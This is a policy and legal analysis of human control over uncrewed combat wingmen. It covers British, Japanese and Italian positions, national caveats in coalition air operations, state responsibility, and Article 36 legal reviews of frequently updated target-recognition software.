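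Staff must also limit the system's behaviour. These limits may be on place, time or function, as in a pre-delegated approval. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, had criticised the government's position for lacking human control over where and how long a system operates. JSP 936 addresses only part of that criticism, because it requires some limits but not specifically on time or area.

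UNA-UK also wanted people to understand the target profiles that trigger an attack. JSP 936 requires staff to work out how much each group of users needs to understand. It accepts that a machine-learning system's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. A pilot could therefore know that a classifier is right 99% of the time without knowing why it labelled a particular aircraft a bomber.

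The directive singles out AI used in "kinetic effects", which include firing missiles, for extra scrutiny. If the remaining ethical risk is severe or critical, the decision goes to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. For an AI assistant that advises a pilot, staff should identify other sources of the same information so that they understand how strongly the software influences the decision. This is only a recommendation, but it would help a pilot who sees only a red symbol.

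JSP 936 does not list permitted and forbidden systems, because the ministry believes compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. Its cover note describes much of the directive as an aim, since many supporting tools were still in development. The directive does not specify whether a pilot must approve each target, but a squadron could use it to find out who has to settle that question and record the answer.

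The RAF wants its uncrewed wingmen to perform tasks "without continuous human control", recognise targets automatically and keep working when disconnected. The possible uses it has analysed include finding and attacking targets in defended areas. Its strategy says that the service still has to resolve the debate on "ethical and legal employment".

It may not have long to do so. StormShroud, the RAF's first aircraft of this family to enter service, supports fighter pilots by blinding enemy radars. Armed aircraft are to follow. Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition* reports that in July 2026 the head of the air force said he wanted an operational wingman before the end of the decade. BAE Systems is developing one, the Brontanax, at its own expense, and it will give the RAF its first operational experience with such aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Brontanax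 Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat*. Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomous combat aircraft unveiled for Royal Air Force missions* lists precision strike among the missions for the wingman that BAE unveiled that month.

*UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group critical of the spending, lists £5 billion for drones and more than £5 billion for military AI in the British government's four-year investment plan. A further £1.8 billion is for a "Digital Targeting Web".

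In November the head of the RAF, Sir Harv Smyth, said that technology must "enhance human judgement, not replace accountability", according to Forces News' *Airpower*. Like NATO's principle of responsibility, this statement does not settle who approves a target. Smyth expects uncrewed fighters to start flying in British airspace in 2027.

### Japan: human involvement and minimum force

At the UN talks in 2019, Japan said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It repeated this in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which described such weapons as operating without human involvement. Japan also defended systems with some autonomy, because it expects them to reduce human error and the number of people its forces need.

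The bomber order is acceptable if "human involvement" includes setting the limits, but not if it means that a person must decide on each target. Japan's diplomacy suggests the first reading. In March 2023 it joined Britain, the United States and four other governments in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would prevent weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. They would not require a person to approve every target.

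Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines on the responsible use of AI in equipment development in June 2025. Officials first sort projects by risk, based on how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review. A project fails if the equipment could not comply with the law or would be a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. A technical review follows, covering matters such as human responsibility, reliability and operators' understanding of the AI.

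An armed wingman that identifies its own targets would almost certainly count as high risk. But these guidelines are for research and development. They can stop the ministry from building a wingman that nobody controls, but one that passes the review could still receive a narrow or very broad order in a war.

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war. Since 2014, governments have interpreted it as allowing force only under three conditions: Japan has been attacked, or an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival; there is no other appropriate means of responding; and Japan uses no more force than necessary.

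These conditions do not determine who or what releases a weapon, and Japanese warships already carry automatic guns to shoot down missiles. The third condition could still restrict the orders a pilot gives a wingman. An order to attack two types of bomber approaching Japan is fairly easy to defend as the minimum necessary, but an order to attack any fighter in an area for an hour is much harder, because nobody knows in advance how many aircraft that will include or what they will be doing.

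Peacetime rules are stricter. Japanese pilots who intercept an intruding aircraft have traditionally been allowed to fire only in self-defence or a comparable emergency. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the government relaxed this rule for uncrewed aircraft, including balloons, that endanger people or air traffic. A wingman on such a patrol would have to determine whether anyone was on board the intruder, which radar often cannot show. A person should therefore decide whether to fire, preferably after looking at a camera picture.

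Another provision lets members of the Self-Defense Forces use weapons to protect military equipment, including aircraft. They may not injure anyone in doing so, except in self-defence or an emergency. The law does not give this power to a wingman's software.

Japan has begun research on uncrewed wingmen, but it must decide separately how they will release weapons. *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025), a study for the Italian institute IAI, reports that Japan has budgeted for research on combat networks that join crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In December 2023, Japan and the United States also agreed to research AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly with the new fighter. If Japan adopted American software, it might also get the consent step that the US Air Force now uses, but it would still have to decide when its pilots must use that step.

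### Italy: a weapon within the chain of command

Italy's position is close to that of France and Germany. In 2024 it joined them and several other European countries in a working paper for the UN talks. The paper kept the French and German two-tier approach, under which states would renounce only lethal weapons that are completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

The bomber order seems to pass this test because a commander sets the limits, the wingman stays within them and the commander answers for the result. But the word "completely" makes the test easy to pass, as it does in Germany's 2021 coalition agreement. Whether Italy would accept a broader order, such as "any fighter in this area for an hour", depends on the rules for the second tier, which the UN talks have not yet produced.

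Italy is the only GCAP partner in the EU, so its companies must meet the European Defence Fund's condition on human control to get the fund's money for a wingman. Italy's AI law, adopted in September 2025, exempts the armed forces' defence activities and requires only that they respect constitutional rights. The constitution rejects war as an instrument of aggression and as a way to settle international disputes. Like Japan's Article 9, this provision affects when the country may fight more than who may approve a target.

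The Italian defence ministry values GCAP mainly for military capability, technology and investment, according to Marrone's account of its planning documents. The air force wants the fighter to be the centre of a network that includes uncrewed combat aircraft, a field in which Italy lags. One way to catch up is to work with a foreign manufacturer. In 2025 Italy's Leonardo formed a joint venture with Baykar, which builds the Kizilelma drone. Baykar has not said who approved the Kizilelma's missile shot in November 2025, so if the Italian air force were interested in the aircraft, it would need to find out whether it has a consent step and, if so, how that step works.

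Marrone found little political opposition to GCAP in Italy, in contrast to the bitter dispute over the American F-35. GCAP's supporters have stressed Italy's equal share and access to the fighter's technology. These arguments concern national control of the aircraft, which is different from a pilot's control of an attack, because Italy could have all the source code and still let the software choose the targets.

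Italian scholars have dealt with the second kind of control more directly. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose that people should normally select targets themselves, and that governments should agree on exceptions for particular weapons and situations. Defence against incoming missiles is the clearest candidate for an exception. A wingman could not attack bombers in a marked box unless governments had agreed to allow it. This proposal is stricter than the Italian government's position, and easier to test, because an air force would have to name the exception it was relying on.

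### May a wingman attack within limits set earlier?

The best evidence that all three governments would accept such an attack is a report on how states should comply with humanitarian law, adopted in May 2023 by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The group includes all three and works by consensus. Under the report, states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a system may engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits would have little purpose if a person had to approve every target. The three governments therefore appear to accept that some weapons will select targets within set limits, though not that a wingman should be one of them.

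| Country | What it has stated | What we can infer | What these statements leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Setting parameters in advance can count as human involvement | Yes, if the ministry accepts the particular use | How narrow the limits must be |
| Japan | It will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement | Probably yes for a narrow order | Whether involvement means setting limits or approving each target |
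| Italy | States should renounce lethal weapons completely outside human control and a chain of command | Probably yes, if a commander sets the limits and answers for them | How much control the remaining weapons need |

The inference is strongest for Britain, because its policy describes this form of control in almost the same terms. For Japan and Italy, it is based on what they have promised not to build, and governments often reject an extreme case without deciding about the cases just short of it. Either country could require a person to approve every attack on a crewed aircraft without contradicting those promises.

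### What GCAP settles, and what an export would carry

Britain, Japan and Italy are developing a fighter together. BAE Systems' *Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), the industrial partners' brochure, describes a fighter that connects crewed and uncrewed aircraft and gives its pilot "key and actionable information". The brochure does not mention who approves an attack or releases a weapon.

The treaty that the three governments signed in December 2023 created an organisation to manage the programme, with a steering committee of national representatives and an agency to carry out its decisions. A rule on weapons release would be unusual in such a treaty. RUSI's analysis appeared after the signing and after the partners had agreed on initial requirements for the aircraft, but it listed three questions as still undecided: how to divide control between pilot and machine, how far outside sources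 should guide the pilot, and how many other aircraft a pilot could direct. The partners may have settled some of these questions since, but they have not announced a common rule on who may release a wingman's weapons.

Britain, Japan and Italy may never adopt a common rule on weapon release. According to Marrone, GCAP's principles of "Freedom of Action" and "Freedom of Modification" give each country full operational and technological sovereignty over the core aircraft. Britain could therefore let a pilot approve targets in advance while Japan required consent for each one, with different software in the same fighter. RUSI asks how much national variation the programme can allow before it loses coherence. The partners could agree on a minimum, such as software that never sends a firing order without a named person's approval, and let each country add stricter rules, but a country free to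 modify its own aircraft could also remove the minimum.

The rule would be looser still for exports. When Britain shares or exports AI that it has developed, Ministry of Defence staff "should" satisfy themselves, as far as possible, that its use would fit British policy. When Britain adopts foreign AI, they "must" make sure that it does. The difference is understandable, because Britain does not control its customers' forces. The weaker wording for exports also means that British policy would not oblige a foreign air force to approve each target.

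Japan and Italy mostly control who may buy the fighter. Japan had to relax its export rules for GCAP, and in March 2024 its cabinet allowed direct sales of the aircraft to other countries. At the time, buyers had to have a defence transfer agreement with Japan and not be at war, and the cabinet had to approve each sale. Italian law puts restrictions on exports to countries that are at war or seriously violate human rights. These rules could keep the aircraft from a reckless government, but they do not specify who must consent to an attack once an approved buyer has it.

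The partners could add such a rule to a sales contract, or deliver software that requires approval for each target. A contract is hard to enforce once a war has begun, so the software would be the better safeguard. But it would last only if buyers could not change the software, and customers dislike that kind of dependence. Italy resented the "black boxes" in the F-35, and Japan turned down an American fighter design in 2018 partly because the manufacturer would disclose too little of its technology. Both countries would have to ask their own customers to accept a locked system.

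## Different national rules in one combat cloud

If Britain, Japan and Italy each write their own rules into the GCAP fighter, three identical aircraft could fly in one formation with different limits on what their wingmen may attack. A NATO operation could bring a dozen air forces into one combat cloud, each with its own limits. Allies have worked together despite such differences for decades because each country had people in the chain of command who could refuse on its behalf. The last of these people was usually the pilot of the aircraft carrying the weapon, but an uncrewed wingman has no pilot on board.

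### Caveats and red cards

A national caveat can tighten NATO's agreed rules of engagement for a country's own forces but not loosen them. It might rule out all ground attack, or only attacks on certain kinds of target.

Each country in a coalition air campaign usually also sends an officer, known as the red card holder, to the air operations centre. With help from lawyers and intelligence staff, this officer checks the targets that planners want to assign to the country's aircraft. If the officer refuses a target, the planners either drop it or look for another country's aircraft to attack it.

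In the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the largest allies could also block a target for everyone. France refused or delayed several targets in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later claimed credit for bridges still standing there. According to Human Rights Watch, NATO planned to bomb Serbian state television on 12 April but postponed the attack because France disapproved. It bombed the station eleven days later, on 23 April, killing 16 people. NATO considered the station part of a military communications network, while critics considered it a civilian broadcaster even though it aired propaganda.

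In 2011, the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Divining Intent Over Libya in Unified Protector* reports that NATO's air commander, Lieutenant General Ralph Jodice, mostly avoided infrastructure and chose command posts and weapons stores as targets. Some governments set tighter limits. The Netherlands and Spain sent fighters to patrol the no-fly zone but not to bomb. Germany, which had abstained in the UN vote, withdrew its crew members from NATO's radar aircraft over the Mediterranean. Sweden, then outside the alliance, sent Gripens that took reconnaissance pictures, and its parliament later allowed them to do so for more purposes.

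NATO could work around these limits because other countries were willing to bomb. Those countries flew 9,700 ground attack sorties, out of more than 26,500 sorties in the whole operation. But *NATO's Lessons From Libya* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that Jodice and outside experts did not want the campaign to be a template. Against an enemy with strong air defences, planners would have fewer aircraft to spare and less time to find one whose country would allow the strike.

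A red card holder also needs enough information to judge a strike. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after the Dutch red card holder had approved the target. The explosives inside destroyed much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands knew too little to use its right to refuse well. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the country had depended too heavily on information from its partners, above all the United States.

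### A Dutch sensor, a German pilot and an American wingman

A combat cloud could divide one attack among three countries, and part of the network already exists. Lockheed Martin's *Mission Integration Takes Flight at Ramstein Flag* describes an exercise with the Dutch air force in which a gateway connected the F-35 to allied command networks.

Suppose a Dutch F-35 photographs a broadcasting tower that the enemy's army also uses for its radio network. A German Eurofighter pilot sees the picture through the combat cloud and approves an attack. The nearest armed wingman, which is American, fires. Suppose also that the Dutch government has barred its forces from attacking civilian infrastructure, that Germany allows this attack if a legal adviser agrees, and that American rules require only that a commander judge the tower to be a military objective. These rules are invented, but real ones differ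 in the same way.

All three countries' rules apply, along with the coalition's common rules, but each country's rules cover only its own people and equipment. The Dutch caveat bars the Netherlands from taking part in an attack on the tower, but it doesn't bar the other countries from attacking. Whether the Dutch crew may send a picture therefore depends on whether sending it counts as taking part. A caveat written for aircraft that drop bombs may not cover that, and the crew may not know what the picture will be used for when they send it.

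The three countries can also refuse at different times. The Netherlands can withhold the picture, but once it is in the cloud, Dutch officers can only object. The German pilot can refuse until launch. The United States can set conditions when it lends the wingman, or keep an operator who can cancel the attack, but it loses the judgment of an American pilot in the aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian pilots reportedly broke off dozens of bombing runs because they could not identify the target well enough under Australian rules. An uncrewed wingman will break off on its own only if someone has foreseen the problem and programmed it to do so.

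More vetoes mean fewer attacks, and the size of the reduction depends on how much the countries disagree. Suppose each of the three countries would refuse one target in ten. If their reasons were unrelated, 73% of targets would pass all three checks, compared with 90% if they all refused the same targets.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Suppose the army had stopped using the tower, and the German pilot approved the attack despite having evidence of this. Germany would be responsible for the pilot's decision, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. This is one of the general rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001.

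The American position is less clear. Under the commission's rules, if one state places its soldiers or officials fully at another's disposal, the state that directs them is responsible for what they do. A wingman is equipment, so lending it is closer to supplying a weapon. If an American operator also had to consent to the shot, the United States took part in the decision and could be responsible alongside Germany. The same would apply if an American commander had assigned the wingman to this attack knowing that the tower was civilian.

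The Netherlands supplied only the picture. Article 16 of the commission's text makes a state responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the assisting state. The commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act. An honest Dutch mistake about the tower would therefore not make the Netherlands responsible under Article 16. The Red Cross reads the Geneva Conventions more strictly and considers assistance unlawful if the assisting state expects violations, even if it does not want them. The United States disputes that reading.

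A combat cloud makes it harder for a country to claim ignorance of an ally's attack. If Dutch officers can see on their displays that a German pilot has approved an attack on the tower, and they know the soldiers have left, their silence could count against the Netherlands. Some governments may therefore prefer their officers to see less, which would be more dangerous for civilians near the target.

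Treaties can also bind one country in the chain and not another. Germany and the Netherlands have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. The convention lets its members fight beside countries that use these weapons, but a member may not expressly request them when the choice of munition is exclusively its own. A German pilot who selected cluster bombs from an American wingman's list of weapons could breach this rule, and arguably the ban on using them. The simplest safeguard is a cockpit display that never lists cluster bombs for a German pilot.

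More than one state can be responsible for the same attack, but victims may find no court that will hear their case. Relatives of people killed at the Belgrade television station sued 17 European NATO members at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2001 the court dismissed the case because the victims had been outside those states' jurisdiction, so it never decided who was responsible. The court took a broader view of jurisdiction in a 2025 judgment on Russia's war in Ukraine, so a similar case might now get further. Investigators would still need a record of which country supplied each piece of evidence and which gave each approval.

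### Building national limits into the network

Engineers have four main ways to make a shared network respect national rules. Air forces can combine them.

| Option | Added delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats as machine-readable limits | Almost none in flight, but hours to write and test a change | The caveat depends on a judgment that software cannot make |
| The owner country must also send a release command | Seconds to minutes | The link fails, or the national officer lacks evidence |
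| Restricted data sharing | Little if software filters the data, minutes if a person does | The pilot decides with less evidence |
| Wingmen obey only their own country's pilots | None if one is in position | The only wingman in position belongs to an ally |

To make a caveat machine-readable, staff would write each limit as a condition on the target type, place, weapon, expected damage or approving officer. Before the cloud offers a wingman to a pilot, software would compare the planned attack with the limits of every country involved. This could save time, because planners would no longer choose an aircraft and then learn that its government objects. The software also needs an "unknown" result, in addition to "permitted" and "forbidden". For example, if a country bars attacks near hospitals and the map of a town is incomplete, the software should return "unknown" and refer the decision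 to a person.

Such a file would leave out a lot, as the Libya campaign shows. NATO classified fighters there as "pro-Gaddafi" or "anti-Gaddafi", and Jodice did not want to get into a "pickup truck versus pickup truck war". No sensor can measure which side a pickup's driver supports. Governments may not have settled their own rules either. *Allies divided over goals and command structure of Libya mission* (Shackle, 2011) reported that the British prime minister and foreign secretary would not rule out targeting Muammar Gaddafi on the same day that the head of the armed forces said Gaddafi was "absolutely not" a target. An engineer encoding the British position that evening would have had to ask the government which statement applied.

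Secrecy is another obstacle. Governments often classify their caveats, since an enemy who knew them could place missile batteries where one ally's aircraft may not strike. The cloud could hide each country's file and return only whether a strike is allowed, but anyone who asked about enough targets could work out most of the rules.

National control of the release command preserves the red card more directly. The American wingman in the example would fire only after receiving authenticated messages from both the German pilot and an American officer. If each independently answers within 20 seconds 80% of the time, both answers arrive in time only 64% of the time. Jamming either link also stops the attack. The American officer can approve a class of targets in advance, but that turns the second command into another machine-readable limit. Without the evidence, the officer is in the same position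 as the Dutch red card holder before Hawija.

An ally could still use the wingman for tasks other than firing weapons. NATO's drone control standard, STANAG 4586, which TRENDS Research & Advisory dates to 2002, defines levels of interoperability that run from receiving a drone's data to controlling its payload, then its flight, and finally its take-off and landing. A missile is a payload too, so armed wingmen need a separate permission for firing. A German pilot could then point the American wingman's camera but not release its weapons.

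Restricted data sharing would let the Netherlands mark its picture "for air defence only", so that the cloud withheld it from anyone planning a ground attack. NATO already has standards for attaching confidentiality labels to data, though a label that limits what the data may be used for is harder to enforce once software has fused the picture with other evidence. The restriction is meant to keep Dutch forces out of a bad attack, but if Germany goes ahead anyway, withholding the picture can make a mistake more likely. In the earlier example of 200 aircraft, "hostile" labels were far less reliable without a second independent check.

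Withholding information about one's own aircraft also has a drawback. During the Kosovo campaign, the United States planned attacks by its stealth aircraft in a separate tasking order that most allies did not see. This protected secrets, but left allied planners with an incomplete list of friendly aircraft in the air. With uncrewed wingmen, the same practice would increase the risk that one ally's software labels another ally's aircraft "unknown".

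If wingmen obey only their own country's pilots, responsibility is much clearer and nobody has to translate a caveat for an ally, but pilots have less flexibility. Suppose three countries each bring four wingmen, and each aircraft has an independent 20% chance of being in position to attack a given target. A pilot who can use all twelve has a 93% chance of finding at least one in position, compared with 59% for a pilot limited to four. A small contingent that loses two fighters could also have nobody left in the air who may command its wingmen.

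For ground attack, allies should accept that drawback at first and keep release authority within each country, while sharing as much evidence as they can. Machine-readable limits can serve there as an extra way to block a shot, but they should not replace a national officer's consent. Pooled wingmen make more sense against cruise missiles and attack drones over allied territory, because these targets carry no people and governments largely agree on what to shoot.

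### What commanders said in 2026

Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands US Air Forces in Europe and NATO's Allied Air Command, described both kinds of mission in September. He expects wingmen to defend against one-way attack drones and cruise missiles, according to *USAFE boss shares 'vignettes' for CCA drone employment in Europe* (Harper, 2026). If an enemy invaded NATO territory, the wingmen could also destroy air defences and perhaps attack ground forces. Hinds expected experiments in Europe "pretty soon" but did not say whether one country's pilot might approve a shot by another country's wingman.

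Allies already share the defensive mission with crewed fighters. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Dutch F-35s under NATO command shot down drones in Polish airspace, and that an Italian fighter shot down a suspected Russian drone over Lithuania the night before Hinds spoke. In both cases, the pilot came from the country that owned the aircraft. Replacing that pilot with an uncrewed wingman would be simple if the same country kept release authority, but much harder if the nearest ally took it over.

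Hinds also directs the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), the institution in Germany where Anderson works. JAPCC's July roadmap, *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), proposes a "sovereign-aware" data architecture that would pool essential information while respecting national sensitivities. The roadmap, which is not NATO policy, also calls on allies to define authority, responsibility and rules of engagement for autonomous action. It places a wingman's "custodial operator" in a crewed aircraft or at a command post, but does not specify whether that person must come from the country that owns the wingman.

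In one of the roadmap's scenarios, wingmen shoot down attack drones "as authorised", then land at dispersed sites where other NATO members refuel and rearm them. Technicians from a country that forbids a certain attack could therefore load the missile used in that attack. National caveats would have to cover this form of assistance too.

The Pacific allies are further along technically. In June, a Boeing official said American and Australian fighter pilots would be technically able to take turns flying the same MQ-28, according to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* General Kevin Schneider, who commands the US Pacific Air Forces, made clear in July that permission was a separate matter. Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*, quotes him as saying that once the two air forces' test teams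 have taken their work together further, their operators can start looking at "command and control architectures, authorities, exactly how we would use this". An MQ-28 had flown with an American F-15EX in an exercise earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the fighter's crew gave it any orders.

Schneider also described American pilots flying Australian F-35s under an agreement between the two air forces. This is a useful precedent because the pilot and the aircraft belong to different countries. But the flights were part of an exercise, so they did not test what happens when American rules permit an attack that Australian rules forbid.

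The European work has concentrated on making equipment compatible. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Club* (Newdick, 2026) describes an effort to connect a wide mix of allied wingmen. The Netherlands has agreed to acquire prototypes with the United States, and the U.S. Air Force promises "seamless data sharing" in *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*. In 2024 General David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, said allies could both share and protect their proprietary technology, as Aviation Week reported in *USAF Sees Secure Cooperation With International CCA Programs*. Protecting a country's rules on attack is a separate problem that a common radio format does not solve.

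Germany wants its own combat cloud to work with allied networks. Defense Archives' *Germany moves to reframe FCAS with National Plans*, written before the joint fighter was cancelled, describes technical talks with Britain and Italy on compatible data links. The shared Franco-German-Spanish cloud has a less certain future. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026) found that companies had cooperated well on it, but that contracts had expired or soon would, and that any continuation would need new objectives. If the three governments do continue, they could agree on how a wingman receives a national caveat and what it does when two caveats conflict before companies settle the format of an attack order.

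## Legal review of software that keeps changing

A combat cloud could comply with every ally's caveats and still run software that no lawyer has examined. Before a party to Additional Protocol I adopts a new weapon, it must check whether international law would prohibit its use. This weapons review works well for a bomb, which stays much the same for decades, but the software that recognises targets for an uncrewed wingman may change between two flights.

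### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether the protocol, or any other international rule that binds the state, would prohibit the use of a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so one aircraft may go through several reviews.

Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain are all parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, but both review weapons as a matter of policy (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Turkey, where Baykar builds the Kizilelma, is not a party either.

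*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) finds a second basis for reviews in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which commits states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. That article binds the United States too, and it is not limited to new weapons or to the time before a weapon enters service. Buchan agrees that it requires a review before fielding, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36. If Goussac and Liivoja are right, an update to a wingman already in service needs legal attention whether or not it makes the aircraft "new".

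Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review. In Britain, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), navy, army and air force lawyers carry it out at a ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when the ministry commits to buying it and when it enters service. Their evidence includes trials, live firings and computer models. The procurement team checks that the lawyers have understood the technology, and two lawyers sign the legal advice.

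Reviewers first ask whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, as the 2008 convention does for cluster munitions. If no specific rule applies, they turn to general ones such as distinction. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

Legal reviewers often approve a weapon only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use.

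### Which part of the network to review

Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as a single weapon system because it links every step from identifying a target to engaging it. Software that only advises people can still be a "means of warfare" if it informs their choice of targets. Buchan's examples include Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures for human analysts to check. On this view, a wingman's recognition software needs legal review even if it only shows a pilot a red symbol.

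Britain, too, reviews data links and software that processes target data. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. American lawyers could therefore review a wingman without reviewing the cloud software that labels its targets, unless they count that software as part of the weapon.

A wingman's behaviour can also change when its own software has not. Suppose an ally retrains the recognition model on its own aircraft, and the new model reports higher confidence values. An American wingman that accepts any label with confidence above 90% will now accept more of the ally's labels, even though it is still running the software that the lawyers approved. Testing every combination of software versions is rarely possible. If the fighter, the wingman, the cloud and the missile each have three versions in service, there are 81 combinations.

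Manufacturers advertise how quickly they can change their software. Airbus compares its wingmen's mission system to a smartphone that runs applications from different suppliers, and promises that updates will adapt it quickly. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Saab wants to deliver software in days and weeks instead of months and years. In February 2026 the US Air Force validated common interfaces for its wingmen's interchangeable mission software, the Lieber Institute reports. Approving an aircraft type therefore no longer determines whose software will fly it.

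Armed forces have good reasons to update this software quickly. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors stopped recognising them. They conclude that forces may have to update such software within hours. Even if updates arrived only once a week, a legal team that needed six weeks for each review and handled one at a time would review about nine of the year's 52 updates. The other 43 or so would either wait or go into use without a review.

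### One update from training to release

Suppose enemy fighters start carrying new equipment that changes their radar echo, and the wingmen's software misses one in ten of them. Engineers retrain the model and run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded tracks. The figures are invented.

| Result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighters labelled hostile, out of 1,000 | 900 | 960 |
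| Business jets labelled hostile, out of 200 | 2 | 16 |
| Other aircraft labelled hostile, out of 8,800 | 88 | 44 |
| Tracks labelled correctly, out of 10,000 | 9,810 | 9,900 |

The retrained model does better on every overall measure. It finds more fighters, and its false alarms fall from 90 to 60. But it is eight times as likely as the old model to classify a business jet as hostile, perhaps because business jets are about as long as fighters and the retrained model gives length more weight.

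The harm depends on where the wingmen fly. Business jets make up about 2% of the non-hostile aircraft in the test. Near a city where business jets make up half, the old model would mislabel one aircraft in every 100 on average, and the new model would mislabel more than four.

Engineers will find the problem only if they break down the results by type of aircraft and the test includes enough business jets. With only ten business jets, there is a 43% chance that the new model makes no mistakes on them. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the engineers need to test about 300 business jets without an error. These have to be different flights in different conditions, because 300 recordings of one jet on one afternoon are much weaker evidence.

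Peacetime flying can supply many of these recordings. The new model can run on a wingman in "shadow mode", where engineers log its labels but neither the pilot nor the weapons software receives them. Most airliners and business jets broadcast their identity, so engineers can check the labels against those broadcasts afterwards. They also need to replay the tracks with the transponder reply removed and with jamming added, because a civilian aircraft with a fault is in the greatest danger. They should then run the whole network to see whether the fusion software catches a wrong label or passes it to the pilot.

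The test results would probably not make the wingman unlawful. No treaty sets a maximum error rate, and a weapon that is dangerous near business jets may be usable where there are none. A reviewer could allow the new model over a closed area of sea and require the old one elsewhere, or require a pilot to look at a camera picture before approving any target of that size. Rejecting the update altogether would also be dangerous, because the old model misses 60 more enemy fighters in every 1,000, and those fighters can shoot at friendly aircraft. If both models stay in service, ground crews may load the wrong one.

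### Who can stop the update

A legal review normally produces advice, and an official then decides whether to field the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), also by Goussac and Liivoja, argues that if the review finds normal use would be unlawful, that finding should overrule any advice in favour of using the weapon. If the lawyers find the weapon lawful under conditions, the official can still refuse it on technical or ethical grounds. US Army policy requires a legal review before the army fields any weapon. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the earlier opinion is no longer valid and the army's lawyers in Washington must write a new one.

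None of these people can block an update they never hear about. In the business jet example, someone first has to decide whether the change is big enough to send to a lawyer, and that person may be an engineer at the manufacturer who has seen only the overall accuracy. It would be better if the wingman ran only software digitally signed by a government test office, and if that office signed only after seeing results for each type of aircraft. The test office could then stop the update even if the manufacturer and the squadron both wanted it.

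### Which changes need a fresh review

Governments and scholars differ on which changes should trigger a new legal review. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews a system again after "any change" in its use or capability. A Belgian officer quoted by the ICRC said that Belgium does so when a modification alters a weapon's function. For Buchan, the change must be "material". Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software so that it also attacks the enemy's networks would.

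The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a negotiating draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), proposes a similar threshold. States should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so this review would not apply to a wingman that needs a pilot's approval for each target, even though a faulty model could mislead that pilot too.

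Words like "material" and "significant" are reasonable but hard to apply before testing. The business jet update looks like an improvement unless someone breaks down the results by class. Tests of each class therefore have to come before the decision about whether to review an update.

| Change | Fresh legal review? |
|---|---|
| A correction that saves fuel | No, but record the decision |
| Retrained model, same types of target | Yes, if errors rise for any protected type or the test has too few examples to tell |
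| New type of target | Yes |
| Lower confidence needed for a "hostile" label | Yes |
| Use near a city after approval for use over the sea | Yes |
| Pre-delegated approval in place of per-target approval | Yes |
| New way of combining labels in the cloud | Yes, if it changes which tracks become hostile |
| New treaty obligation | Yes, even if the software stays the same |

When British lawyers conclude that equipment needs no legal review, they record the decision in a "non-review". They also consider whether the equipment changes the performance of anything connected to it. A short non-review for each minor software update would give investigators a record of who had judged it harmless.

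### Comparing the proposed solutions

Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from the first concept through use in service. Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require continuous review because the duty applies only to something new or materially changed, which is the more natural reading of the text. But a state that waits for a material change before reviewing software again must be able to detect one, so engineers have to keep monitoring the software even if lawyers review it only occasionally.

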